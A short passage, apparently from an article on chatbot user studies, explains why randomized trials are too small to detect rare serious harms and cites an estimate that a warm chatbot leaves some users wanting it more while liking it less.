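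Random assignment doesn't help much with detecting rare, serious harms. If a harm affects one user in 1,000 and a new model doubles the rate, a trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. None of these trials had more than about 2,300 participants in total. A group average also can't show whether a chatbot harmed a particular person. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a warm chatbot adds one person in 23 to the group that wants it more and likes it less, but they can't identify that person.
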